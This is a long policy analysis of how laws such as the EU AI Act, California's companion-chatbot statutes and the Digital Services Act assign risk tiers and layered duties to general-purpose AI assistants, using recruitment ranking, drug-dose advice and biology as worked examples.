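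### How a provider could escape

The easiest way for a provider to avoid the high-risk tier is to exclude high-risk uses. It would have to name the excluded uses in the terms, usage policy, adverts, tutorials and technical documents, and stop publishing customer stories about recruitment. "Do not use this product to score, rank or filter job applicants" is better than "Not for high-risk uses", which is probably too vague to count as a concrete limit. Some providers had started to write restrictions into their licences before the Commission published its draft.

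A clear exclusion has a second benefit under the 2026 amendment. A customer who turns an ordinary assistant into a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider must normally supply documents, technical access and information about known failures. The original provider does not have to supply any of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

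A provider could instead limit the function so that it no longer influences decisions. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment a person will make. According to DLA Piper, software that organises the information in CVs, finds duplicates or plans interviews may therefore stay outside the tier. The provider must still document its reasoning and register the system. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that this exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

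A provider can't avoid the tier by dividing the work into small steps if the steps together still shape the outcome, for example by having one tool extract skills from CVs, a second compare them with the job description and a third sort the results. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft extends this principle to AI agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

The provider could also remove the ranking function from the assistant and sell it as a separate recruitment product. That product would be high-risk, but the assistant would not be, as long as the provider consistently excluded recruitment from it. This is probably the best result for everyone if customers respect the division, but some will use the assistant to rank applicants if it still can and costs less.

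### The case for the rule

A person who loses a job opportunity because of a biased ranking suffers the same harm whether a specialist recruitment tool or a chatbot produced it. If only the specialist tool were high-risk, its maker would have to control the quality of its data and document its testing, while the maker of a general-purpose competitor would not. Employers would have a reason to choose the less regulated product.

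The rule also stops providers from gaining by being vague. Without it, a provider does best to describe its product as "for any task", because that attracts every customer and commits the provider to nothing. Under paragraph 12, a provider that wants lighter duties has to say what its product is not for, which also helps customers. CEE Legal Matters reports that the most advanced buyers already study usage policies when they negotiate licences, and one lawyer it quotes expects providers to start advertising their permitted uses as well as their performance.

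Employers are also often poorly placed to take responsibility for a high-risk system. In another of the article's examples, an employee uses Microsoft's Copilot assistant to filter job applications, although Microsoft forbids customers to do this. The employer might then become the provider of a high-risk system without its managers knowing. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry calls the Act's provisions on this a "massive time bomb". An employer in that position can't inspect the training data or change the model. If the assistant is already classed as high-risk, its developer has to do much of that work.

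However, the rule protects employers best when providers don't exclude high-risk uses, and paragraph 12 encourages providers to exclude them. Once a provider does, an employee who ignores the exclusion can leave the employer with the duties.

### The case against it

Cost is the most obvious objection. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The figure comes from a trade news site and does not apply to every system, so it is only a rough guide. If it is roughly right, a large AI company would barely notice the cost for one assistant. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is at least about 370 times the upper estimate.

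But an average cost per system is a poor guide to the cost of a system with an open-ended purpose. A recruitment tool needs tests for recruitment, while an assistant deemed suitable for every listed use would need evidence about exams, credit, asylum applications and many other uses, each with different data and different people at risk. Two providers with one high-risk system each could therefore face very different bills. The burden would be greatest for smaller companies, and any cost to customers would be extra.

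Providers may withdraw functions rather than comply. BusinessEurope's 2022 warning about losing access to AI systems is somewhat persuasive here, although it concerned the Council's text and BusinessEurope represents the companies affected. Compliance costs money and brings the risk of fines, while writing an exclusion costs almost nothing. A careful provider might ban all recruitment work, including tasks that would be exempt, such as planning interviews. Small employers that cannot afford a specialist tool would be among those who lose out.

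The most serious objection is that the high-risk tier could include too many systems to be useful. The Commission's draft describes the category as limited and proportionate, and as covering only systems that pose a significant risk. That is hard to reconcile with a tier that includes every assistant whose marketing page doesn't restrict its uses. An inspector with a list of high-risk systems could no longer tell the systems that rank applicants every day from those that write emails.

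Inspectors also have limited time. Under the draft, providers assess whether their own systems are high-risk, and authorities supervise them. Uuk describes an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain that urges the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare under the rules for frontier AI. The letter concerns models, but the EU would need the same capacity for systems if hundreds of general-purpose assistants were added to the high-risk tier. EU device law also classifies software by whichever of its medical purposes falls in the strictest class, but this is easier to manage because most devices have only a few such purposes.

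If nearly all providers publish exclusions, most assistants will leave the tier, and this objection will largely disappear. But if providers write the exclusions into their terms of service and don't enforce them, the gap from 2021 will return.

### Can technical limits make an exclusion credible?

Paragraph 12 applies to documents and does not require a provider to prevent the excluded uses. A company could therefore consistently forbid ranking applicants in all its materials but leave the assistant able to do it. An obvious improvement would be to accept an exclusion only if reasonable technical limits support it.

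The EU already uses a test of this kind. Its ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent depends on a provider's safeguards as well as its intentions. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gives examples of safeguards, including training the model to refuse, filtering its output, restricting how people use it and detecting abuse. The safeguards must reflect the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the prohibited output. The provider must also respond when people get around them.

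The test suits images because a filter can often recognise the harm in the output, even if consent is harder to check. A ranking of applicants is much harder to recognise because the text often doesn't show what decision depends on it. A filter can easily catch someone who uploads five CVs and asks which person should get the job, but it can't easily catch someone who removes the headings and asks which of five people writes most clearly. A careers teacher might harmlessly make the same request with invented applicants.

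When the riskiest use sets the tier for the whole system, mistakes in filtering out that use matter more. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 ask it to rank real applicants. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the rest would block 950 rankings and miss 50. It would also refuse about 10,000 harmless requests. The provider could loosen the filter to refuse fewer harmless requests, but it would then miss more of the rankings.

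Limits on accounts and connections are more promising than limits on individual requests. A provider can refuse to connect its assistant to recruitment software, or offer that connection only in a separate high-risk product. It can also ask business customers how they plan to use the assistant and look for accounts that process thousands of CVs. These measures don't restrict ordinary users. They would miss the occasional manager who pastes in a few applications, but they would cover the large-scale use that affects most applicants.

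Technical limits would therefore partly close the gap, and they would keep an overcrowded tier free of assistants that rarely rank people. Useful functions would still be lost, because a working limit removes more than a disclaimer does. The limits would also work poorly for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove the filters and the developer can't see what they do. The 2026 regulation accounts for this by making the way a system was released one factor in assessing the provider's response to misuse.

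For hosted assistants, the Commission could strengthen paragraph 12 without requiring a perfect filter. As in the Council's 2022 text, it could refuse to recognise an exclusion if the provider knows that customers regularly ignore it but does nothing. A provider that sees recruitment agencies routinely uploading CVs would then have to stop them or accept the high-risk duties.

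## Can a general-purpose AI system be tiered by its dominant function?

Under the dominant-function rule, an assistant that people mostly use for email would legally count as an email tool. The rule is easy to apply, and it spares providers and customers the duties that come with rare uses. It also gives a sensible result when a product has one obvious purpose. For example, software that ranks job applicants and drafts the rejection letters would count as a recruitment tool.

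A general-purpose assistant has no obvious main function, so a regulator would first have to define "dominant". The FDA has an easier task when it determines a product's primary mode of action, because it can compare how much each part contributes to one overall therapeutic effect. Drafting emails and ranking applicants don't contribute to a common effect. An AI regulator could instead define dominance by share of use, stated purpose, revenue, or how much the system contributes to a decision.

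### What people do with chatbots

The most detailed public evidence on share of use comes from OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations from the consumer product. According to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT*, the researchers started with 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to July 2025 and drew one message from each, so that long chats by heavy users could not dominate the sample.

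David Deming, who co-wrote the study, describes the next step in his newsletter forklightning. OpenAI's GPT-5 assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using the ten previous messages as context. The team checked the model's labels against human judgement on a separate set of chats, then merged the topics into six groups. The three largest groups are below, with two narrower topics for comparison.

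| Topic | Share of messages | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.3% | Tutoring, how-to advice, health and fitness |
| Writing | 28.1% | Editing the user's own text, translation |
| Seeking information | 21.3% | Facts, products, recipes |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | Writing and fixing code |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | Personal problems, companionship |

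Practical guidance leads writing by 0.2 percentage points, which is a weak basis for deciding a company's legal duties. The shares also change quickly. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* notes that writing fell from 34% to 24% of messages within a year, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Which use ranks first depends on how finely the researchers divide the messages and which messages they count. Looking up specific facts is first among the 24 separate topics, while writing leads among messages about work, with about 40%.

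The same three groups were still ahead in August 2026, though images and other multimedia had grown to 7.8% of messages, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, six months after signing up, individual users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried.

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, publishes a similar series. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations by what Claude produced, using a sample that the company now collects continuously. The most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

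Anthropic's previous report covered a million conversations from one week in February 2026. The ten most common tasks together made up 19% of use on Claude's website and apps, down from 24% in November 2025, according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic Economic Index shows Claude usage diversifying across lower-wage tasks*. With use spread this widely, it is hard to call any one task dominant.

### What the usage figures leave out

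None of these categories matches a legal category. A manager's request to critique five CVs might fall under writing, and a question about a drug dose might fall under health and fitness, along with workout plans. Anthropic points out that the type of output doesn't reveal its purpose. The OpenAI classifier also had no information about the user's job, so it could not distinguish a nurse from a patient.

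The OpenAI study left out business and education accounts, people under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, people who had opted out of training, and banned accounts. The missing business and banned accounts matter a lot for risk. Large-scale ranking of applicants is more likely to happen in business accounts, and some of the most dangerous requests presumably came from people whom OpenAI then banned. OpenAI's newer figures, in *Signals individual data* (2026), run to September 2026 but still exclude business accounts and Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI warns that they probably understate business and technical uses.

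A regulator would also depend on the provider for the usage figure that determines the provider's tier. A handful of AI companies hold the data on real use, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges, and the analyses they publish often address questions they chose themselves. Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of Claude's use in 2026, but its own staff ran the data collection. That is a decent start for research, but a company facing possible fines would have reason to define the categories in its own favor.

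### Revenue and stated purpose

Revenue is easier to audit, and it can suggest a different dominant function. Most use of individual ChatGPT accounts has nothing to do with work, yet OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI* reports that business customers supplied more than 40% of the company's revenue and were expected to match consumers by the end of 2026. These figures don't show how much revenue each function brings in. A subscriber pays one price for email, recipes and drug questions together, so any division of that money among them would be a guess.

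An inspector can read the provider's stated purpose, but the provider writes it, and most providers of general-purpose assistants don't name a main purpose. The European Commission's draft guidelines don't ask for one either. A provider whose system has several uses must describe them so that an assessor can check each one, according to Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6*.

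### When a small share is a large number

Even if a regulator solved all these problems and could measure the dominant function exactly, the rule would still ignore the system's other functions, which many people use in a popular assistant. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If 1% of them use a function, that is 12 million people a week.

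Conversations about suicide are a real example of a use too rare for any measure of dominance to pick out. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reported that this came to 1.2 million people, and the same rate would give 1.8 million at the 2026 user count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, so it evidently didn't let share of use decide where to put its effort.

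### An illustrative calculation

The invented figures below, for a million uses of the assistant from earlier sections, show how much a function's share of use can differ from its share of harm. Expected harm is the number of uses times the chance of serious harm per use times severity. One unit is one ordinary serious harm, such as a qualified applicant wrongly losing a job.

| Function | Uses | Chance of serious harm per use | Severity | Expected harm | Share of total harm |
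|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 800,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 0.08 | 0.5% |
| Hiring | 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 30% |
| Drug doses | 149,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1.49 | 9% |
| Biology | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 10 | 60% |

Email accounts for 80% of the uses but only about 0.5% of the expected harm, while biology accounts for 0.1% of the uses and about 60% of the harm. A tier based on email, the dominant function, would therefore leave nearly all of the expected harm not covered by any duties.

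Since the numbers are made up, it is worth checking which conclusions survive different ones. If a biological disaster were only 1,000 times as severe as an ordinary harm, biology would contribute one unit, and hiring would become the largest source with about two-thirds of the total. Email's share would rise to only 1%. To match biology in the original table, email would have to be 125 times as dangerous as assumed. So the riskiest function depends heavily on guesses about rare disasters, while the case against using email to set the tier hardly depends on them at all. (The calculation also adds up the functions as if they never affected one another.)

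Counting past incidents wouldn't fix the rule. On these figures, 100 million uses would produce about 500 hiring harms and eight email harms, with a 90% chance of no biological harm. The regulator's records would probably show a problem with hiring but no incidents for biology, the function with the most expected harm.

Under the dominant-function rule, a company can also lower its product's risk tier by adding low-risk features. A company that sells a tool for ranking applicants could add a free email feature. Once customers used email more than ranking, the product would drop out of the high-risk tier, even though it would still rank applicants the same way.

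### Asking what a decision rests on

A much better version of the idea is to assess how much the AI contributed to a particular decision, regardless of what else the product does or how often.

The US government applies this test to its own agencies. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which defines AI as high-impact if, among other things, an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone. The law firm Wiley quotes the definition in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Agencies must apply risk management practices to high-impact uses, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The memorandum imposes no duties on private employers.

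The wording is "a" principal basis, so the AI doesn't have to be the single most important factor. An interview and an AI score could both qualify. The Federation of American Scientists explains that the Biden administration's earlier memorandum used "principal basis" to define AI that affects people's rights. The Trump administration kept the phrase when it replaced separate categories for rights and safety with a single one.

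OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) still applies the M-25-21 definition and shows how the test handles a general-purpose product. OMB considers it impracticable for agencies to report every use of ordinary commercial software individually, so for most such uses, agencies only certify each year that the uses exist. They must still report each high-impact use individually. An agency could therefore cover email drafting with the annual certification, but if it relied on the same assistant to rank applicants, it would have to report the ranking separately.

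Applying the test takes care because one process can contain many decisions. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, the assistant picks ten, and a manager interviews those ten and hires one. The manager could fairly say that the interview was the main reason for the hire, but the assistant's output was probably the only reason the other 190 applicants were rejected.

### The AI Act's exemption for minor tasks

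Article 6(3) of the AI Act addresses the same question through an exemption for minor tasks, which applies only if the system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. In recruitment, the exemption's four alternative conditions might work as follows.

| Condition | Might qualify | Would probably not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Putting the contents of CVs into a standard form | Scoring the CVs |
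| Improving finished human work | Polishing the wording of a manager's written assessment | Changing the assessment's conclusion |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Flagging that one recruiter marks far lower than colleagues | Replacing that recruiter's marks automatically |
| Preparatory task | Translating applications before anyone assesses them | Choosing which applications a manager sees |

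According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A preparatory task must come before the assessment and have very little potential effect on it. If a system flags unusual past decisions, a person must properly review each flag. According to Airia's *EU AI Act Part 3*, this means considering the flag alongside all the original evidence. The Act still bars exemptions for systems that profile people, so even the examples in the middle column could fail to qualify if the software evaluates applicants' personal characteristics.

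Providers can't avoid a high-risk classification just by putting a person in charge of the final decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) points out that, under the draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because it can't change what the system is for. The kind of human involvement can still help a provider show that a task is narrow or preparatory.

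The exemption could let a provider treat parts of an assistant differently, but only if those parts can be separated. The law firm Freshfields says a component can stay outside the high-risk tier if it is genuinely separable, is strictly procedural or preparatory, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A standalone CV formatter could meet that description. The exemption is much harder to justify for a chatbot that lets a user ask for formatting in one message and a ranking in the next.

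The American and European tests could easily classify the same tool differently. A score that a manager weighs against an interview and two references might materially influence the result without being a principal basis for it. Different parties also apply the two tests. A US agency classifies its own use and can see how its staff make decisions, while an EU provider declares its system exempt before sale, based on how it intends customers to use it.

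### Where nobody can see the reliance

Both tests work best for formal decisions, such as those on benefits, loans or large-scale hiring. These decisions follow a fixed procedure, use the AI's output at a known step, and leave a record of the result. An inspector can read the procedure and compare the AI's recommendations with the final decisions.

If staff follow 99% of an assistant's rankings, the rankings may be very good, or the staff may have stopped reading the applications. A trial with invented applicants can help tell which by including some deliberately wrong rankings and counting how many the reviewers catch. Another test is to have one group assess applicants before seeing the AI's ranking and another group afterwards, then compare their choices. An agency or large employer could run such trials fairly cheaply, but the provider of a general-purpose assistant can't run them for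 millions of customers whose procedures it has never seen.

Most reliance on chatbots is also far less formal. In July 2025, 52% of ChatGPT messages asked for information or advice instead of a finished piece of work. Deming reports in forklightning that when work messages were matched to standard job activities, "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" ranked first or second in every occupational group with enough data to compare. Helping people make decisions is thus one of ChatGPT's main uses, and it leaves little trace. A provider that has the conversation may not learn what the user did next, and an employer that has a manager's decision may not know the manager consulted a chatbot.

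The drug-dose function is even harder, because a patient who asks how many tablets to take and then takes them has relied completely on the answer, but no institution has made a decision that anyone could inspect. The biology function falls outside both tests, because the danger is that a user learns how to make a weapon, and no official or employer makes a decision about another person. In the invented example, that function alone accounts for about 60% of the expected harm.

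## How do layered duties divide responsibility between a model and its uses?

Layered duties divide responsibility among the company that trains the model, the company that turns it into a product, and the organisation that uses the product. The EU's AI Act already works largely this way. A Californian law and an older EU law on online platforms each impose duties relating to chatbots because of a single function.

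### The chain in the AI Act

The first layer of duties falls on the provider of the general-purpose model. Since August 2025, the provider has had to keep up-to-date technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can do and to meet their own duties. Its other baseline duties are to have a policy for respecting copyright and to publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model is among the most advanced, which carry further duties for systemic risk.

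These duties are fairly light. The provider doesn't have to test the model on job applications or medical questions, since it may not know whether anyone will use it for either.

The provider of a high-risk system must meet the full set of high-risk duties, from risk management to the conformity assessment. Suppliers of inputs to the system must agree in writing how they will share information and assist the provider, as Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) explain in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE.

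The last layer of duties falls on the deployer, which must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the high-risk system in use, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. An employer that uses such a system to help make decisions about job applicants must also tell the applicants.

Incident reporting is also layered, since the Commission's draft form for serious incidents with high-risk systems is separate from its form for models with systemic risk, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes.

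### How a customer becomes a provider

Companies don't always stay in the role they started in. Under Article 25 of the Act, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
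3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose assistant, so that the system becomes high-risk.

As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain* words it, a company that only rebrands a system can assign the duties to someone else by contract. A change of purpose matters more for general-purpose AI, because the original provider may have built nothing for the high-risk use.

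Suppose the developer of the four-function assistant consistently excludes the hiring function from its own product but licenses the underlying model to a start-up, which builds a recruitment tool. A retailer buys the tool to rank applicants for jobs in its shops.

| Company | Role | What it owes for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of the model | Documentation, information about the model's abilities, and a written agreement with the start-up about further help |
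| Start-up | Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, data quality, testing, conformity assessment and monitoring after sale |
| Retailer | Deployer | Following the instructions, human oversight, keeping logs, telling applicants and reporting serious incidents |

This division is sensible because the developer knows the model, the start-up knows what the tool is supposed to measure, and the retailer knows what its managers do with the rankings.

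Now suppose the retailer, to save money, has its personnel department rank applicants with the ordinary assistant. The retailer has arguably changed the assistant's purpose, which would make it the provider of a high-risk system. It would then owe a conformity assessment for software that it cannot inspect. The developer would not have to help, because it had clearly ruled out the change. Without that exclusion, the developer would probably keep the provider's duties under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines. A consistent exclusion in the developer's documents therefore moves nearly all the work from the developer, which has AI engineers, to the retailer.

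By contrast, the system and deployer layers barely affect the assistant's biology function, so any duties for it have to apply to the model.

### A companion function in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied to "companion chatbots" since January 2026. It defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses in natural language and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions.

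The law therefore depends on what a chatbot can do, while the AI Act's high-risk tier depends mainly on what the provider intends. The law firm ZwillGen draws this contrast and thinks the definition is presumably aimed at most general-purpose language models on the market. The exemptions support that reading because they cover, for example, a bot used "only" for customer service, productivity or technical assistance, and few people would describe a general-purpose assistant that way.

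The law seems to cover ChatGPT, though there is some doubt. A legislative analysis, California Legislature's *SB 243*, contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini with services like Replika, which its maker markets as a companion. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* also expects continuing uncertainty about general-purpose products. But the law's definition doesn't mention marketing, and CalMatters (2025) gave ChatGPT as an example of a chatbot the law would regulate.

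Most of the duties address the danger that led to the law. The operator, whoever makes the chatbot available to users in the state, must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. Under the protocol, the operator must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it is AI. Starting in July 2027, the operator must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

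None of this requires the operator to test the chatbot's emails or its rankings of applicants. A rule based on the dominant function would have missed the companion function, which accounts for very few of ChatGPT's messages.

California amended the law on 10 September 2026, when the governor signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The full text is on GovBuddy, a legislative tracking site (*SB 1119*, 2026). From July 2027, operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. Operators that let children use a companion chatbot must also take reasonable measures to stop it from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest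 in a child or claiming to be conscious.

One provision requires an operator to try to prevent the chatbot from diagnosing or treating a child, unless the chatbot is designed for that and the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

Other provisions apply well beyond the companion function. By default, a child may spend at most one hour per session and two hours a day with an operator's companion chatbots, and only a parent can change these limits. If a general-purpose assistant meets the definition, time spent on algebra counts toward the limits just as time spent confiding in it does.

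The changeover may also leave a gap in protections for minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards users the operator knows are minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. SB 1119 sets no start date for the deletion, so it appears to take effect under the state's usual rule on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the replacement duties. The self-harm protocol for users of all ages stays in force throughout.

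### A search function in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot subject to these duties (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*).

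Before the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, lawyers debated whether a service that writes its own answers instead of listing links could be a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it could, because a service's legal classification should depend on what it does for its users. The Commission's announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

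ChatGPT qualified for DSA designation on the size of its search function alone. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report 159.1 million search users in the EU, up from the 120.4 million that OpenAI had disclosed by October 2025. They say these are only part of ChatGPT's European users, because many conversations never involve a web search.

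OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. It will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors, elections and mental well-being. It will also have to pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Until then, ChatGPT has only the general duties of a search engine. The Commission and OpenAI have treated those duties as applying since 2024.

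It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, whereas the designation of Snapchat concerned its social network and not its messaging service. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and they think there is a case that the chat function is one.

If they are right, a single function will subject almost the whole product to the strictest duties, much as the highest-risk rule would. Otherwise, OpenAI and the Commission will have to separate search from chat within the same conversation. For example, a user might ask about an election, get an answer from the web, and then ask a follow-up question that the model answers without searching.

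A new function can also bring new duties. A few weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that companies would be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. OpenAI will therefore have to include its advertising system in the risk assessment and publish a searchable record of the ads.

### Should the law regulate processes or uses?

Coglianese and Crum argue that detailed rules don't work for multifunctional AI because its uses, and the problems they cause, vary so much. A rule written to stop a chatbot from inventing court cases does not protect a teenager at risk of self-harm. They also doubt two more flexible approaches. Performance standards set a result and let companies choose how to reach it, while liability makes companies pay after something goes wrong. Both depend on monitoring and enforcement, which are difficult when the uses are so varied.

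They instead prefer management-based regulation, in which the law requires a company to identify its own risks, plan how to control them and keep checking that the plan works. Food safety law works this way in many countries. A factory has to find and control the points where contamination could occur, but the law doesn't prescribe how to make the food.

The assistant's developer would have to look for risks in all four functions and in unlisted uses, and the retailer would have to look for risks in its own hiring. The AI Act's risk-management duty and California's child-safety assessment both take this form. A company could still produce an impressive risk plan and change nothing. Coglianese and Crum accept that the approach needs regulators with enough money, talented staff and constant vigilance, which are demanding conditions.

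Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, are more sceptical of regulating the model at all. Software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or screens tenants always helps someone make a decision about a person, so it raises recurring concerns about fairness and transparency that a regulator can address with common rules. General-purpose models have no such shared purpose. A rule can target only their technical properties, such as size or computing power, which are often poor guides to harm. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

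They make a similar argument about testing. A test of a task-specific system has an obvious target, covers a limited range of inputs, and gives the same result when someone else repeats it. A general-purpose model has no single task to measure, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, and the results may be a poor guide to how the model performs in a real job.

Some older regulatory tools work better than others for general-purpose models. Laws on employment, credit and housing still work when a company uses such a model for decisions in those areas. Disclosure rules can fit badly. Wang and colleagues cite a New Mexico bill that would require developers to disclose which factors in the data produced an output, a requirement that makes sense for a credit score but not for a chatbot. They recommend regulating uses and their effects, using technical measures sparingly, and looking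 for ways to limit harm at every point between the model and the person affected.

This argument is strong for hiring but much weaker for the biology function. There, the danger comes from the model's ability, and the user may be a criminal trying to make a weapon, who would not carry out an impact assessment.

Meyers and colleagues accept layered duties but think the AI Act is based on too simple a supply chain, in which a model goes into a system and the system goes to a deployer. In practice, one product may combine several models, some of them trained on the outputs of others. Cloud platforms that host large numbers of models have a lot of influence, but the Act barely covers them. AI agents, which carry out changing tasks on their own, don't fit neatly into either the high-risk system or the general-purpose model category.

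Meyers and colleagues would still make one company primarily responsible before a product goes on sale, to avoid duplicated work. After the sale, every company in the chain would have to share what the others need to deal with problems. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run such cloud platforms, were among the project's supporters, so some caution about its preference for flexible principles is reasonable, although the proposal would also give those platforms more to do.

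### When nobody declares the use

Layered duties work best when someone has said what the system is for. If a manager at a small firm uses an assistant to rank job applicants without telling anyone, and the assistant's terms forbid this, the firm may legally owe the provider's duties. In practice, though, nobody carries them out, and no authority knows there is anything to inspect.

Information about problems can also fail to pass between companies. Meyers and colleagues point out that providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no duty to monitor them after release, and the Act does not require those providers to exchange reports of serious incidents with the companies that build on or use their models. If several employers noticed that an assistant ranked women lower, its developer might never hear about the pattern.

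A lawmaker could avoid relying on declarations by using a capability trigger, as California does. This works for companion chatbots because the main duty, a protocol for referring people in distress to a crisis service, is reasonable for nearly any chatbot. It would work badly for hiring because almost every assistant can rank CVs. Every provider would owe a long list of expensive duties, and the high-risk tier would again contain too many systems.

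Other laws fill part of the gap. A firm that discriminates against job applicants can break employment law regardless of what software it used or whether anyone declared that use. This gives applicants a remedy, but usually only after the harm, and only if they find out about the discrimination.

### When several duties cover the same risk

In late 2027, a company offering a chatbot to a distressed 15-year-old in California will need a self-harm protocol under SB 243 and a crisis protocol under SB 1119. Under both laws, these duties apply in addition to those in other laws. If the company offers the same chatbot in Europe as a very large search engine, it will also have to assess risks to minors and mental well-being there.

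The technology trade group TechNet complained that the two Californian laws overlap, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the June draft. The final law addresses some of this overlap. It deletes the older duties towards known minors and lets an operator reuse a risk assessment made under another law if the scope and effect are substantially similar. A similar provision covers audits. An operator can also complete one assessment for a group of comparable chatbots.

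Reuse is a good way to avoid duplicated paperwork, and other lawmakers could easily copy it. But two companies may still each assume the other has done the testing. A model developer might leave hiring tests to the start-up, while the start-up relies on the developer's general claims about bias. The written agreements that the AI Act requires should name who runs each test.

### Small companies that cannot inspect the model

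A shop with 40 applicants a year can't examine a model's training data or learn much from its own results. Suppose a ranking tool shortlists 20% of men and 15% of women. With 20 male and 20 female applicants, the shop would see four men and three women shortlisted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A start-up that tests the tool on 2,000 applications from each group would see 400 men and 300 women shortlisted, and chance almost certainly wouldn't explain that difference.

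The main reply is to make the company that builds the tool responsible for testing it. The builder doesn't have to understand the whole model either. Once it settles on a task, it has much of what Wang and colleagues say general-purpose testing lacks, including a clear target and a limited range of inputs. The shop keeps duties it can manage, such as reading the instructions and making sure someone competent reviews the rankings.

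This reply fails when Article 25 turns the shop itself into the provider. A start-up can also be in a weak position, because a large developer has little reason to negotiate special terms with a small customer. The Act exempts other open-source suppliers from making written agreements with providers of high-risk systems, but it doesn't exempt suppliers of freely downloadable general-purpose models, even though a developer may have no idea who has downloaded its model. Meyers and colleagues want the AI Office to clarify suppliers' obligations, partly so that suppliers don't stop offering useful components.

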